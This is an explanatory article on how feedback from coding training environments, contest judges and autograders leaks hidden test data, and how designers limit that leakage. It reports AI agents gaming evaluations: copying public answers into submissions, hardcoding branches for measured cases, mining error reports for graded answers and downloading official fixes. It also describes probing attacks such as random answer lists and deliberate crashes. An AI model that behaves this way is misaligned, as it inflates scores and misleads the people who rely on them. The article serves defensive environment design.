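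Ordinary competitors seem to do much less damage than this attack could. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But the entrants were mostly trying to build good models, whereas training changes a policy in whatever direction raises the reward.

### The Ladder mechanism

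Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the best so far. The *Ladder mechanism* works with the error rate, so lower is better, and has a step size $\eta$:

1. The host computes the new submission's error rate and keeps it private.
2. If the error rate is more than $\eta$ below the last reported figure, the host rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and reports it as the new best.
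3. Otherwise, the host repeats the old figure.

Suppose an environment has 100 hidden tests and a step of 0.05. The first program fails 30 tests, so the environment reports 0.30. The second fails 27, and the environment reports 0.30 again. The third fails 21, and the environment reports 0.20. In the random-list attack, most submissions would now return the previous figure, so the attacker would have very few lists to combine.

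The reported error rate can fall by a full step, $\eta$, only about $1/\eta$ times, so a short record of when it fell and to what value describes the full history of reports. With 100 submissions and a step of 0.1, Blum and Hardt's argument limits that record to 144 bits. Reporting the exact count on 4,000 tests each time could release almost 1,200 bits. With fewer possible histories, the policy could have reached fewer programs by reading the reports, so it is less likely that one of them fits the tests by luck.

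For a suitable step size, the gap between the reported figure and the true error rate of the best submission is, with high probability, at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{\log^{1/3}(kn)}{n^{1/3}}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant factor. The number of submissions $k$ now appears only inside a logarithm, while under ordinary scoring the error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later improved the rate from $1/n^{1/3}$ to $1/n^{0.4}$ with a randomised version.

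These guarantees are useful only with many tests. With 4,000 tests, 100 submissions and a step of 0.1, Blum and Hardt's full formula limits the error to at most about 21 percentage points with 95% confidence, but with 20 tests it gives no useful limit. The mechanism did much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. A version that sets its own step size kept the bias small under the random-list attack, and it barely changed the top ten when Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real Kaggle submissions.

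In a coding environment, the Ladder would report only substantial improvements. This could hide a correct repair, which may change the result of only one test. If one of 20 hidden tests covers century years, adding the Gregorian rule lowers the error rate by 0.05, and a Ladder with a step of 0.1 would not report the improvement.

The environment also needs one record per task, not one per attempt. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if an entrant has $M$ accounts, the host needs about $M$ times as many test examples to keep the same accuracy. Parallel attempts at one task are like separate accounts if the policy can later combine what they revealed.

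### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a different safeguard, for analysts who can see one dataset in full and want to check their results on a hidden one, the *holdout*. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, translates directly into visible and hidden tests:

1. The environment computes the program's pass rate on both sets of tests.
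2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, it reports the visible rate. The policy knew that rate already, so it learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden rate with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

A program uses up the budget only if its scores on the visible and hidden sets differ by a large amount, as they do when it hardcodes many visible answers. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of these large gaps grows more slowly than the square of that size.

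Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger with 10,000 visible and 10,000 hidden examples whose labels were random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst chose the 500 variables that best matched the labels, using the hidden set to confirm each one. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the hidden set. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and in a second experiment, where some variables did predict the labels, the analyst could still find them.

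Both this method and the Ladder assume that the tests are a random sample of the cases that matter, which is rarely true of test suites for code. When the visible tests are the four easiest, as in the COBALT experiments, even an incomplete program that wasn't fitted to them will do better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones and use up the budget. The gap between visible and hidden results is good evidence of fitting only if the environment divides its tests at random.

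### Setting a submission budget

A designer can turn these results into a limit on submissions. If the replies add up to $k$ bits, Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, proves that with probability $1-\beta$ no submission's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 hidden tests and a tolerance of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the budget is 23 bits. That allows 23 one-bit replies but only two exact counts, because each count can carry 10 bits. With 20 tests, the formula allows no replies at all.

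A leakage budget allows more submissions if only the replies that announce an improvement count against it. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used a one-bit version of the Ladder that reports only whether a submission beat the previous best. They allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million possible sequences of replies ending at the seventh improvement. Identifying one of them takes 24 bits, compared with 50 if every reply counted as one bit.

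In one experiment, agents based on Claude Opus developed machine-learning models for eight datasets. On all eight, one-bit replies led to results equal to or slightly better than those from full numerical scores. An agent that compares quite different approaches may need to know only which is better. The result may not carry over to code, because repairing a single edge case could depend more on small changes in the score.

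The size of the held-out set limits what any of these methods can show. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system that improves its own agents releases only the overall pass rate on held-out cases. On its largest suite, one round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case moved the rate by 12 to 25 points. Suites with fewer than 20 cases have no held-out set.

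### The reward is also a reply

A training environment that shows the policy no reports still sends a reward to the training algorithm. Each sampled program is in effect a submission, and training on its result changes the weights used in later episodes. If GRPO samples eight programs per task and the training run goes through the tasks ten times, it makes 80 submissions per task. Those 80 submissions can reveal up to 80 bits about the tests with a binary reward, or up to 351 bits with a pass-rate reward on 20 tests.

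Suppose the policy initially guesses each of the 20 yes-or-no answers at random. Under a pass-rate reward, programs with the right answer to test 7 score 0.05 higher on average than programs with the wrong one. GRPO makes above-average programs more likely, so over many samples it pushes all 20 answers toward the correct ones. The random-list attack works in much the same way, except that training stores the combined result in the weights. Under a binary reward, a random list passes about once in a million attempts, so the policy would almost never get a useful update. But if it already gets 18 answers right and guesses the other two, a quarter of its programs pass, and training can quickly teach it those two.

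The reward can only reinforce programs that the policy writes. Without a report, the policy is unlikely to try `if year == 1900`. If it does, and the hidden tests include February 1900, the branch can earn a higher reward and become more common. A Ladder on the reports would not stop this, because the training algorithm needs a reward for every program. Training on each task fewer times, or with new tests each time, would reduce the leak. An answer stored in the weights helps only when the same task comes up again, so it is a warning sign if the training score rises while the score on new tasks stays flat.

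The training experiments described so far did not measure this leak separately from other kinds of overfitting. Gallego's own experiment comes fairly close to doing so, although it selected programs instead of updating weights. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips, and the search kept a new version only if it ran faster on a few measured configurations. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster, 16 had no comparable gain on a configuration the search never measured. Nine of those 16 were tuned to a measured configuration, usually through an explicit branch. One of Claude's programs had a special path for the measured configuration and became 8.1 times as fast there, but ran 10% slower than the original on the unmeasured one.

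Nobody told the models to exploit the measurements, and the task descriptions asked for general code. But the models also read the speed on each configuration, so selection alone may not explain the result. Two of the 16 had an innocent cause, since the original program already ran close to the hardware's limit on the new configuration.

### Agents pressed to raise a visible score

A user who keeps asking for a higher score puts similar pressure on an agent whose weights stay fixed. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly adapted from Kaggle. In each of up to 30 rounds, the agent edited its code, and a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one. The agent's workspace contained the file used to compute that score, including the correct answers. The researchers used a private set to measure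 whether the code had really improved.

The agents exploited the public answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, and at least once on every task. They copied the answers into their predictions in about half of the exploitative rounds and trained on the answers in nearly half. The exploitation rate was 61% for the GPT models and 27% for the Claude models. Models that did better on the private sets tended to exploit more. In a smaller experiment on predicting incomes, all ten runs reached a public score of 100%, while accuracy on the private set stayed near 81%.

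The researchers then varied the user's tone, with 12 runs at each level. By round five, 3 runs under mild encouragement had exploited the answers, compared with 9 under strong pressure and 5 with abusive messages. Harsher wording did not always lead to more exploitation, and 12 runs are too few to rank the levels precisely.

The agents could open the answer file, so these results show how they respond to pressure when the answers are available. They don't show how much agents can learn from scores alone, because the experiment had no condition with the same pressure and the file removed. An explicit instruction not to use the public answers for training, tuning or prediction reduced exploitation from all 12 runs to one. A milder reminder to treat the answers as held-out test data reduced it only to nine. In one task with that reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers,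 then copied them directly into its submission.

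## How tracebacks and error messages reveal test contents

A test runner's ordinary failure output often contains the expected answer in plain text, so a single failed submission can reveal it. With only a pass/fail verdict, a model can learn the answer only slowly, over many submissions. The failure output may also contain several copies of the answer, so removing one can leave the others in place.

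### A failure report, piece by piece

The Python test runner pytest prints a lot of detail by default. pytest's *How to parametrize fixtures and test functions* explains how to run one test function on a list of cases. Three tests of `days_in_month` in that style look like this:

```python
import pytest
from solution import days_in_month

@pytest.mark.parametrize("year,month,expected", [(2023, 4, 30), (2000, 2, 29), (1900, 2, 28)])
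def test_days(year, month, expected):
    assert days_in_month(year, month) == expected
```

The program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes the first two cases and fails the third. pytest then prints roughly this:

```
___________________________ test_days[1900-2-28] ___________________________

year = 1900, month = 2, expected = 28

    @pytest.mark.parametrize("year,month,expected", [(2023, 4, 30), (2000, 2, 29), (1900, 2, 28)])
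    def test_days(year, month, expected):
>       assert days_in_month(year, month) == expected
E       AssertionError: assert 29 == 28
E        +  where 29 = days_in_month(1900, 2)

test_calendar.py:6: AssertionError
========================= short test summary info ==========================
FAILED test_calendar.py::test_days[1900-2-28] - AssertionError: assert 29...
```

The expected answer, 28, appears five times. The table covers the parts of the report, plus two that pytest adds only in some cases.

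| Part of the report | Information about the fault | Information about the test |
|---|---|---|
| Test name and parameters | Which case fails | The input and the answer |
| Arguments | The same, with a label on each value | The input and the answer |
| List of cases above the function | None directly | The inputs and answers of all the cases, including those that passed |
| Source line of the assertion | Which call returned the wrong value | How the test calls the function and checks the result |
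| Compared values | What the program returned | The answer |
| File and line number | Where a crash happened, but nothing useful for a wrong answer | Where the test file is |
| Local variables, on request | The program's values at the moment of a crash | Every variable in the test function |
| Captured output | Whatever the program printed | Whatever the test or its setup code printed |

The list of cases reveals the most, since a single failure exposes every answer in it. But the list can also help the policy write a real fix. The entry for 2000 shows that some century years are leap years, which would make the policy less likely to remove the leap day from all of them.

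The test name contains the answer only because pytest builds the name from the test's parameter values. According to pytest's *Parametrizing tests*, numbers, strings and true/false values appear in the name as they are, while other objects get a label such as `expected0`. Test writers can also choose the names themselves. The name `case-3` would reveal nothing, while `century-year` would give the same kind of hint as the assertion message in the original example.

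pytest's *How to capture stdout/stderr output* explains that a failure report normally includes anything printed during the test or its setup. The model can print intermediate values to find a fault, but a `print` statement left in the test code by mistake can reveal the test data.

### Shorter settings still print answers

pytest has settings that shorten its output, but they exist to make reports easier to read, not to keep secrets. The short traceback style leaves out the arguments and the list of cases but keeps the test name, the assertion line and the compared values. Turning tracebacks off altogether still leaves the summary at the end, with `1900-2-28` in the test name.

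Length limits have the same weakness. By default, pytest cuts its explanation of a failed comparison to 8 lines or 640 characters, whichever comes first, and 28 fits easily within that. In one example from its documentation, pytest abbreviates two lists of fruit in the comparison but also prints the test's source code, which contains both lists in full. A more verbose setting adds the names of passing tests, which may contain answers too.

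These settings also work only if the environment starts the test run. An agent that runs pytest itself can choose its own options.

### Text that the submitted program can influence

The environment controls test names, source lines and compared values, so its designer can inspect them in advance. But the submitted program can influence what exceptions and printed output contain. If the environment returns this text unchanged, it may pass on any information the program could reach while it ran, including test data, even if the environment's own messages reveal nothing.

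*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex used detailed error reports to recover 591 graded development questions and their answers, although this did not help it on the separate test set.

Removing all of the program's output would make debugging much harder. The program's own error message is often the best clue to a crash, and printing values is one of the main ways agents look for faults. The designer can instead limit what the program can access and how much of its output the environment returns.

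### The Avalon-M1 audit

Leaks of this kind are common in real training environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, about a third of them in software. They audited the training logs of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days and merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

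Sixty repositories needed a fix because the environment had returned reference material to the model, such as a correct answer, a grading rubric or the names of hidden tests. This was the most common fault that allowed reward hacking. The next most common, which let a constant answer earn much of the score, affected 16 repositories.

The leaks usually came through the feedback text itself, through extra data attached to a tool's result and copied by the software into the conversation, or through exception messages that the environment showed so that agents could try again.

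After each failed submission, SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of bug-fixing tasks, listed every hidden test by name and showed whether it had passed. A name such as `test_february_1900` would be enough to identify the missing case. Even with neutral names, a separate result for each test can reveal more per submission than a count. Zarov and colleagues changed these reports to include only correctness, the score and counts.

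The figure of 60 is the number of repositories, not episodes, so it doesn't measure how often the model used the leaked information or how much reward it gained. Many of the environments also had nothing to do with programming. But the researchers had audited the environments before the run and found many of the faults only in the logs, which suggests that reading the code before training is not enough.

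Keeping test contents out of failure reports doesn't protect answers that are available elsewhere. In another public collection, OpenSWE, the researchers removed the later project history, which contained the official fixes. A subsequent audit still found downloads of the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

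The audit also found the opposite fault in 23 repositories, where a safeguard had blocked legitimate builds, or the grader or an output limit had hidden results that the agent should have seen. The researchers changed many of the safeguards to record a warning instead of stopping the work. Where they kept a block, the environment now repeats the check on every call, so one false alarm doesn't lock an agent out for the rest of the episode.

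Such errors can slow the agent down and also harm training. If a broken safeguard scores honest work as zero, the training algorithm treats the zero as a real result and makes that work less likely.

### Building the report from permitted fields

One way to clean a report is to start with pytest's full output and delete whatever looks sensitive. The leap-year report shows why this is risky: a filter that removes the compared values would leave four other copies of the answer. It is safer to start with an empty report and add only fields from a fixed list. For the same failure, the result might be:

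```json
{"result": "failed", "passed": 2, "total": 3, "error": "wrong_answer"}
```

The environment sets `error` to a value from its own short list, so no text from the test or the program can enter the field.

pytest makes it possible to collect such fields. pytest's *Basic patterns and examples* describes a hook, a function that pytest calls when it creates the report on each test. The example there writes the names of failed tests to a file. For `test_days`, even that short record would contain the 28, so the designer has to check what each permitted field can hold. A neutral case number would be safer.

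This fix removes the input and both values, which are the most useful details for correcting a wrong answer. Dai and colleagues' models repaired more programs when given such details. A fixed list can also hide problems its author did not foresee. If it has no category for a missing software package, the policy may see only "failed" and start changing correct code.

The list of permitted fields can still include details such as the input and expected output for visible tests, and it then records the designer's choice to show them.

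### Keeping only the program's own frames

Each call in a traceback is a *frame*. Suppose the policy's program crashes on month 12 because its list is too short. The environment can drop the test's frame, which includes the assertion line, and keep the `solution.py` frame and the message "list index out of range". The policy loses very little information, because the remaining frame contains the line that crashed.

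For a wrong answer, the same filter removes everything, because the only frame is in the test. It also removes useful information when the test calls the function differently from how the policy defined it. If the test passes an argument named `year` but the policy named it `y`, Python raises the error at the test's line, before the function starts. The message still includes the name of the unexpected argument, but the policy no longer sees the call that would show how to fix the mismatch.

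Filtering traceback frames protects the test's source code but not necessarily its data. In the sample reports from Hübotter and colleagues' environment, every frame comes from the submitted file, `Solution.py`, but the reports still print test inputs and, for wrong answers, the expected outputs. Python's own error messages can also contain test data. For example, when a program looks up a missing dictionary key, the message normally includes that key, which may come from the test's input.

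pytest has a marker that hides the frames of helper functions, but it is not designed for this purpose. The line that called the helper stays visible, and so does the error message. The `--full-trace` option brings the hidden frames back.

### Keeping the answers out of the program's process

When pytest imports the submitted program, the program and the tests run in the same process and share its memory. Running them in separate processes is safer. The grader sends an input to the program's process, receives the returned value and compares it with the expected answer. The expected answer never enters the program's process, so the program's error messages cannot contain it.

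The second process helps only if the program cannot read the grader's files. Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers on a server outside the sandbox. They decided against running submitted code on that server because that would put it next to the answers. When hidden tests have to enter the sandbox, the environment copies them in when the agent submits its work. The environments that had previously left tests where agents could find them also delete the tests afterwards. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) describes a similar arrangement that adds the tests just before running them.

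Running the tests and the model's code in separate processes makes some tests harder to write. Numbers and text are easy to send between processes, but it is harder to check whether a function changed a list in place or returned a custom object. pytest also can't add its usual explanation of where a value came from, because the call happened in the other process. If the operating system stops the program for using too much memory, the grader may receive only an exit code. Starting a new process for every test also takes time.

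### Limiting the length of the output

A length limit prevents a program from filling the policy's context with text and reduces how much test data its messages can carry. But a limit that allows a useful message also leaves room for many test answers. If each character can be any of 95 printable ones, 640 characters can carry about 4,200 bits, while the answers to 20 yes-or-no tests take only 20 bits. The environment therefore still has to prevent the program from reading the answers.

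Cutting text can also remove information the policy needs. Python puts the error type at the end of a traceback, so keeping only the first few lines may cut it off. Output limits caused some of the hidden results in the Avalon-M1 audit. An environment can avoid this by sending the verdict in a separate field and applying the limit only to the program's output.

### Searching the logs for test contents

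The other repairs can fail unnoticed, so the designer also needs to check what the policy received. Zarov and colleagues record every tool result with its extra data, every error and why the session ended. They search these records for text that looks like a reference answer, among other signs, and confirm each finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

An exact search works well for long expected outputs and distinctive test names, but poorly for a short answer like 28, which legitimate programs also contain.

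A language model can look for less obvious leaks, but it makes many mistakes. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) used two models to search 1,081 agent transcripts for cases where the agent had access to answers. In a sample compared with human judgments, GPT-5.4 found 70% of the real cases and correctly cleared 84% of the other transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42% and cleared 95%.

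When leaks are rare, most flagged records will be clean. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records contain a leak. At these rates, GPT-5.4 would find 35 of them but also flag 152 clean records, so fewer than one in five flagged records would contain a leak. Claude would find 21 and flag about 48 clean ones. Mohl and colleagues conclude that people need to check the flagged records. Their human graders saw the models' results for this sample, which may have made them more likely to agree with the models.

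The search should include anything the agent carries from one task to the next. In *SEAR* (2026), agents write programs to control robots and save what they learn in a library. One library contained a hidden task instruction word for word. Another matched 27 of the 160 instructions in one benchmark and 10 of the 40 in another, so the researchers could not use that library. Their software now rewrites prompts that contain hidden material.

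After a designer fixes a leak, an automatic test can check that it doesn't return. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found two ways answers had leaked into the prompt of their benchmark for reading technical datasheets. They fixed both, added tests for them and reran all their experiments.

A designer can also measure how much a small disclosure helps agents. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* proposes adding the tests' signatures (their function names and arguments) to the prompt and checking whether agents succeed more often than expected. A large improvement would be a reason to keep test names out of failure reports, though some of it could come from agents honestly using the signatures to understand an unclear task description.

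Searching the logs takes no information away from the policy as long as a match only alerts a person. If the environment deletes every matching line, it will also remove legitimate output, such as a debugging message that correctly prints 28.

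## What programming contest judges tell contestants

Organisers of programming contests face much the same choice as designers of training environments. Their judge, a server that runs each submitted program on secret tests, has to report failures without giving contestants a way to pass without solving the problem. Contests differ in how much detail they give about failures and how heavily they penalise wrong submissions, and how safe each setting is depends on the other.

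### Five judges and their rules

The ICPC is a programming contest for university teams. According to its *Judging Notes* (2025), the judge tells a team which of four categories a failed program falls into: wrong answer, time limit exceeded, runtime error or compiler error. This is slightly more detail than pass or fail, because it separates a crash from a wrong answer, but the team learns nothing about the test itself.

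A team that later solves the problem also gets 20 penalty minutes for each wrong try. Solving a problem one hour into the contest after three wrong tries therefore counts as 120 minutes. Compiler errors add no penalty. The scoreboard ranks teams by the number of problems solved and uses the minutes only to break ties.

Local contests in the same style vary a little in how much they reveal. Ateneo ICPC's *Contest Rules* allow only the category, while under DVFU's *ACM competition rules* the judge also gives the number of the first failing test. Because the judge runs the tests in order, a failure on test 12 means that the first eleven passed. Some organisers publish everything after the contest. The archive on NEERC's *Northeastern Europe Regional Contest 2015* (2015) contains the official tests, the programs that generated them and the jury's solutions.

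Codeforces, a site that holds online contests called rounds, runs programs on a small set of *pretests* during the round and on a full set of tests afterwards. Under the default rules that its founder, MikeMirzayanov, posted in about 2012, a contestant whose program fails a pretest sees the category of failure and the number of the first failed pretest. Each earlier try takes 50 points off the score for the problem, unless it failed to compile or failed the first pretest. A 500-point problem also loses 2 points a minute, so one wrong try lowers the score as much as a 25-minute delay. After the round, the contestant keeps the points only if the last program that passed the pretests also passes the full set.

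Contestants can also try to break each other's programs, which Codeforces calls hacking. A contestant who has passed the pretests can lock a problem, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read the solutions of the roughly 40 people in the same room. The contestant earns 100 points for finding an input that breaks a solution and loses 50 for a failed attempt. The victim loses the points for the problem, and Codeforces adds the new input to the victim's pretests.

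Both pretests and hacking have critics. AVdovin wrote *What is wrong with system tests and hacks?* (2024) just after losing a problem on the full test set, but explained that the smaller set, the pretests, exists to shorten the judge's queue. Radewoosh complained that contestants can't tell whether the final tests will go beyond the pretests. Um_nik wanted to end hacking during rounds, and someone argued in reply that pretests are now strong enough to do without it.

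AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, works much like the ICPC but adds a penalty of only five minutes for a wrong try. LeetCode, a practice site, shows the failing input with the expected and actual output and doesn't penalize wrong tries. Practice problems don't decide a ranking, so someone who copies an expected output harms nobody else. Hübotter and colleagues' environment imitates LeetCode's reports, but there the same detail can influence the model's weights.

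The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for secondary-school students, divides each task into *subtasks*, groups of tests with their own limits on the input. Under the 2026 rules, the judge shows a score for every subtask. For an unsolved subtask, it also shows the number of the first test with the lowest score and a reason, such as a timeout, but no test data. Contestants lose no points for wrong submissions, but they get only 50 submissions per task and must wait a minute between them, except in the last 15 minutes of the contest.

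| Judge | Feedback level | Penalty for a wrong submission | When test data comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC | Verdict with a category | 20 minutes, if the team later solves the problem | After the contest, in some regions |
| Codeforces | Category and number of the first failed pretest | 50 points, with exceptions | After the round |
| AtCoder | Verdict with a category | 5 minutes, if the contestant later solves the problem | After the contest |
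| IOI | Score per subtask, with one test number and reason | None, but at most 50 submissions | After each contest day |
| LeetCode practice | Expected and actual output | None | One failing test at a time |

Subtask scores can point to a fault without revealing a test. Suppose the leap-year task had one subtask for the years 2001 to 2099 and another for all years. The faulty program would solve only the first, so the contestant would know to check years outside that range but would still have to remember the century rule.

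### The Olympiad's move to full feedback

According to the IOI archive, before 1994 an evaluator sat at the contestant's computer, typed in the test data and checked the output on the screen. Automatic grading later replaced this, but contestants still had to wait until after the contest for their results.

IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Plovdiv, Bulgaria* (2009) record the first step away from this, which was to add an easy task with full feedback each day. In a panel discussion that week, speakers said grading during the contest would reduce the penalty for small errors and make the event more exciting. They also warned that mistakes in the organisers' test data could make students lose time.

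In 2010 the Olympiad extended feedback to every task but limited it. Under the draft of IOI's *Competition rules*, contestants saw their results on a few simple public tests and had to use a *release token* to see results on the official tests. The draft allowed at least five tokens per task, but the final rule in IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Waterloo, Canada* (2010) allowed two, which renewed after 30 minutes. Contestants without tokens could keep submitting, and those programs still counted. In an informal poll, the national delegations favoured that year's changes. A year later, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Pattaya, Thailand* (2011), contestants could save up tokens but had to pass the public tests before using one.

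The organisers dropped tokens in 2013 to simplify the rules. Ben Burton, who chaired that year's scientific committee, argued that the tokens had amounted to full feedback anyway. According to the discussion in IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Brisbane, Australia* (2013), students with full feedback would spend less time testing their own code, but they would also catch minor mistakes, so their scores would better reflect their effort. A limit on submissions would stop anyone from automating them.

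Nobody ran a controlled test of the change, but an accident that July provided some evidence. On the first day, feedback worked for an hour, was slow for the next two and then stopped for every task except Art Class, according to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Brisbane, Australia* (2013). The organisers had designed Art Class, in which programs had to recognise styles of painting, for use with full feedback. Yet all three perfect scores in the first hour came on the first attempt, and programs that did well on the sample images also tended to do well on the hidden ones.

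The Olympiad's scientific committee therefore proposed leaving the scores unchanged, though it conceded that the day had been unfair. Delegates rejected this 34 to 30, considered reducing the weight of the first day, and finally voted 36 to 32 to keep the scores. The evidence from Art Class may not apply to tasks with only a few sample cases, where contestants have less to check their programs against.

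Some contestants lost points to mistakes that feedback would have revealed. A Swedish contestant's program used far too much memory because of a trivial error, and the organisers rejected the appeal. A Croatian contestant submitted a program to the wrong task. The organisers moved it to the right one, which raised the score from 0 to 38.

The second day confirmed the panel's 2009 warning. Because of an error in one test file, four students spent 30 to 70 minutes looking for a bug their code did not have. The organisers found the error after a query from a student who had used assert statements.

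### Reading the tests through the feedback

A contestant can also use deliberate crashes to read valid test data. Suppose the first test contains a year between 1 and 4,000. The contestant submits a program that crashes if the year is in the lowest third of that range, runs forever if it is in the middle third and otherwise returns a wrong answer. Each reply from the judge cuts the range to a third, so eight such submissions are enough to find the year. At the Olympiad, this would take about seven minutes and leave 42 submissions. If the ICPC judge always started with the same test, the eight submissions would add 160 penalty minutes once the team solved the problem.

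In 2013 the Olympiad shuffled the tests between submissions, which makes it harder to extract the test data. The current rules keep the order fixed. A fixed order lets contestants see whether a change made their program pass a particular test, but it also makes extraction easier.

IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Almaty, Kazakhstan* (2015) record that the scientific committee wanted to restrict feedback so that contestants couldn't learn anything substantial about the secret tests. At meetings the following February, there was concern that contestants might mine the feedback for test data, and a decision was made to limit it further (IOI, *Minutes of the meetings held in Kazan, Russia*, 2016).

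That summer, the organisers also proposed a ban on reverse-engineering the tests. According to IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings held in Kazan, Russian Federation* (2016), delegates asked whether the ban would cover an assertion that only checks whether a branch of the code runs, and some thought analysing data was a legitimate part of computer science. They voted 53 to 18 to drop the rule, then 75 to 0 to bring it back once someone had worded it better. Later that week, the organisers found a program that chose its output according to the range its input fell in, apparently to match the test data. They believed the student had done it only because it was possible.

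Under the present rule, contestants cheat only if they extract test data and also submit a program that would pass significantly fewer tests if the organisers replaced the test set with an equivalent one, such as one generated from a different random seed. Łącki (2022) gives examples in *ISC procedures and policies*. Contestants may use assertions and even extracted data for debugging. They may also submit a program that they know fails on many valid inputs, as long as they didn't use the test data to choose which inputs to ignore. But a condition such as `size(input_array) == 31337 and input_array[2] == 42` is highly suspicious because it isolates one test, as does the hardcoded branch for February 1900.

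### What a wrong try costs

The ICPC's organisers lose little by giving a verdict, because it contains little information and a team that submits again to get another one risks more penalty minutes. Codeforces gives slightly more detail and also penalises wrong submissions, but its main protection is the full test set, since a program fitted to the pretests gets no points if it fails the full tests.

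The Olympiad relies more on its scoring. A subtask's score is normally the lowest score on any of its tests, so writing a special case to pass one test earns nothing if the program still fails another test in that subtask. The limit on submissions, which was 100 per task in 2016, matters less. On the first day that year, 310 contestants made 6,148 submissions, with a median of 17 each, and the most active contestant made 72 across three tasks.

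In the ICPC, one more solved problem outranks any number of penalty minutes. The penalty therefore discourages careless guesses by a team that expects to solve the problem anyway, but a team that is otherwise stuck has nothing to lose by probing. The contest then has to rely on the judge's brief replies to limit what the team can learn.

An environment can lower a policy's reward for wrong tries. Tao and colleagues effectively do this by rewarding a correct first patch more than a correct revision. The penalty gives the policy an incentive to test its own code before submitting, a habit that the Olympiad's committee expected full feedback to weaken. It can also help GRPO learn from easy tasks, because successful episodes in the same group earn different rewards if some needed fewer tries.

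The ICPC's exemption for unsolved problems is also worth copying. Suppose a solution gets a reward of 1, each wrong try subtracts 0.1, and the policy has a 5% chance of success on its next try. If the penalty also applies to failed episodes, another try adds 0.05 on average but subtracts almost 0.1, so the policy would learn to give up. If the penalty applies only to solved episodes, trying again remains worthwhile as long as a late solution still gets a positive reward.

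### Contestants and policies

A contest resembles training in that the tests stay fixed while programs change, and each contestant can submit many times. The main difference is that contestants work separately and meet each problem once, so what one learns about test 7 doesn't help the others and has little value after the contest. In training, the weights combine the results of every attempt, and the policy doesn't forget between passes through the tasks as a person might. There can easily be more attempts than the Olympiad's 50 per task, and a limit on attempts within each episode doesn't restrict the total across episodes.

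Publishing the tests is also safer for a contest than for training. The Olympiad releases them after each day, when nobody can resubmit, so that contestants and team leaders can check the grading. But anyone can later include those tests and the official solutions in a model's training data, so a designer who builds an environment from old contest problems can't assume that the problems' hidden tests are still secret.

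Contests also depend partly on deterrence. An Olympiad contestant who cheats risks disqualification, but a policy responds to such a rule only if the environment detects the violation and changes the reward. The Olympiad's replacement criterion is easier to automate than a judgement about intent, because the environment can generate new tests from another seed and check whether the pass rate falls. This works only if the generator covers the relevant cases. If it draws years uniformly from 1 to 4,000, only 30 of those years are non-leap century years, so most new tests would not distinguish the Gregorian rule from a branch for 1900.

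Hacking could fill that gap, because the attacker reads the program before choosing an input. In training, a second model could be the attacker and try the year 2100 after seeing a branch for 1900. The environment would need to check that each input is valid, as Codeforces does, and have a trusted solution to supply the correct answer.

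## What classroom autograders show students

An *autograder* is software that runs students' programs on a teacher's tests and returns a score. Unlike a contest judge, it is meant to help people learn, so teachers have more reason to explain a failure. But students who can submit at any time may stop checking their own work. According to Turnitin, Kevin Lin, who teaches at the University of Washington, calls this an "autograder-driven development cycle", in which students make small, seemingly random changes and resubmit until every test passes.

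### Expected outputs and hints

*Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments* (Hao, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) compared three levels of feedback detail in a second programming course. Each of the 46 students attended one of three lab sessions, and each session got different feedback on the same three assignments. Students could submit as often as they liked. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

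| Feedback on each test | Students | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks and whether it passed | 16 | 70.0 | 64.5 | 79.5 |
| The same, with expected and actual output | 15 | 95.4 | 86.3 | 83.8 |
| The same, with outputs and hints | 15 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |

Students who saw expected and actual outputs scored 25 and 22 points higher on the first two assignments but only 4 points higher on the third. Hints, which covered the five most common mistakes on each test, made no significant difference. The paper doesn't mention separate tests for grading, so some of the higher scores could come from programs written just to match the expected outputs.

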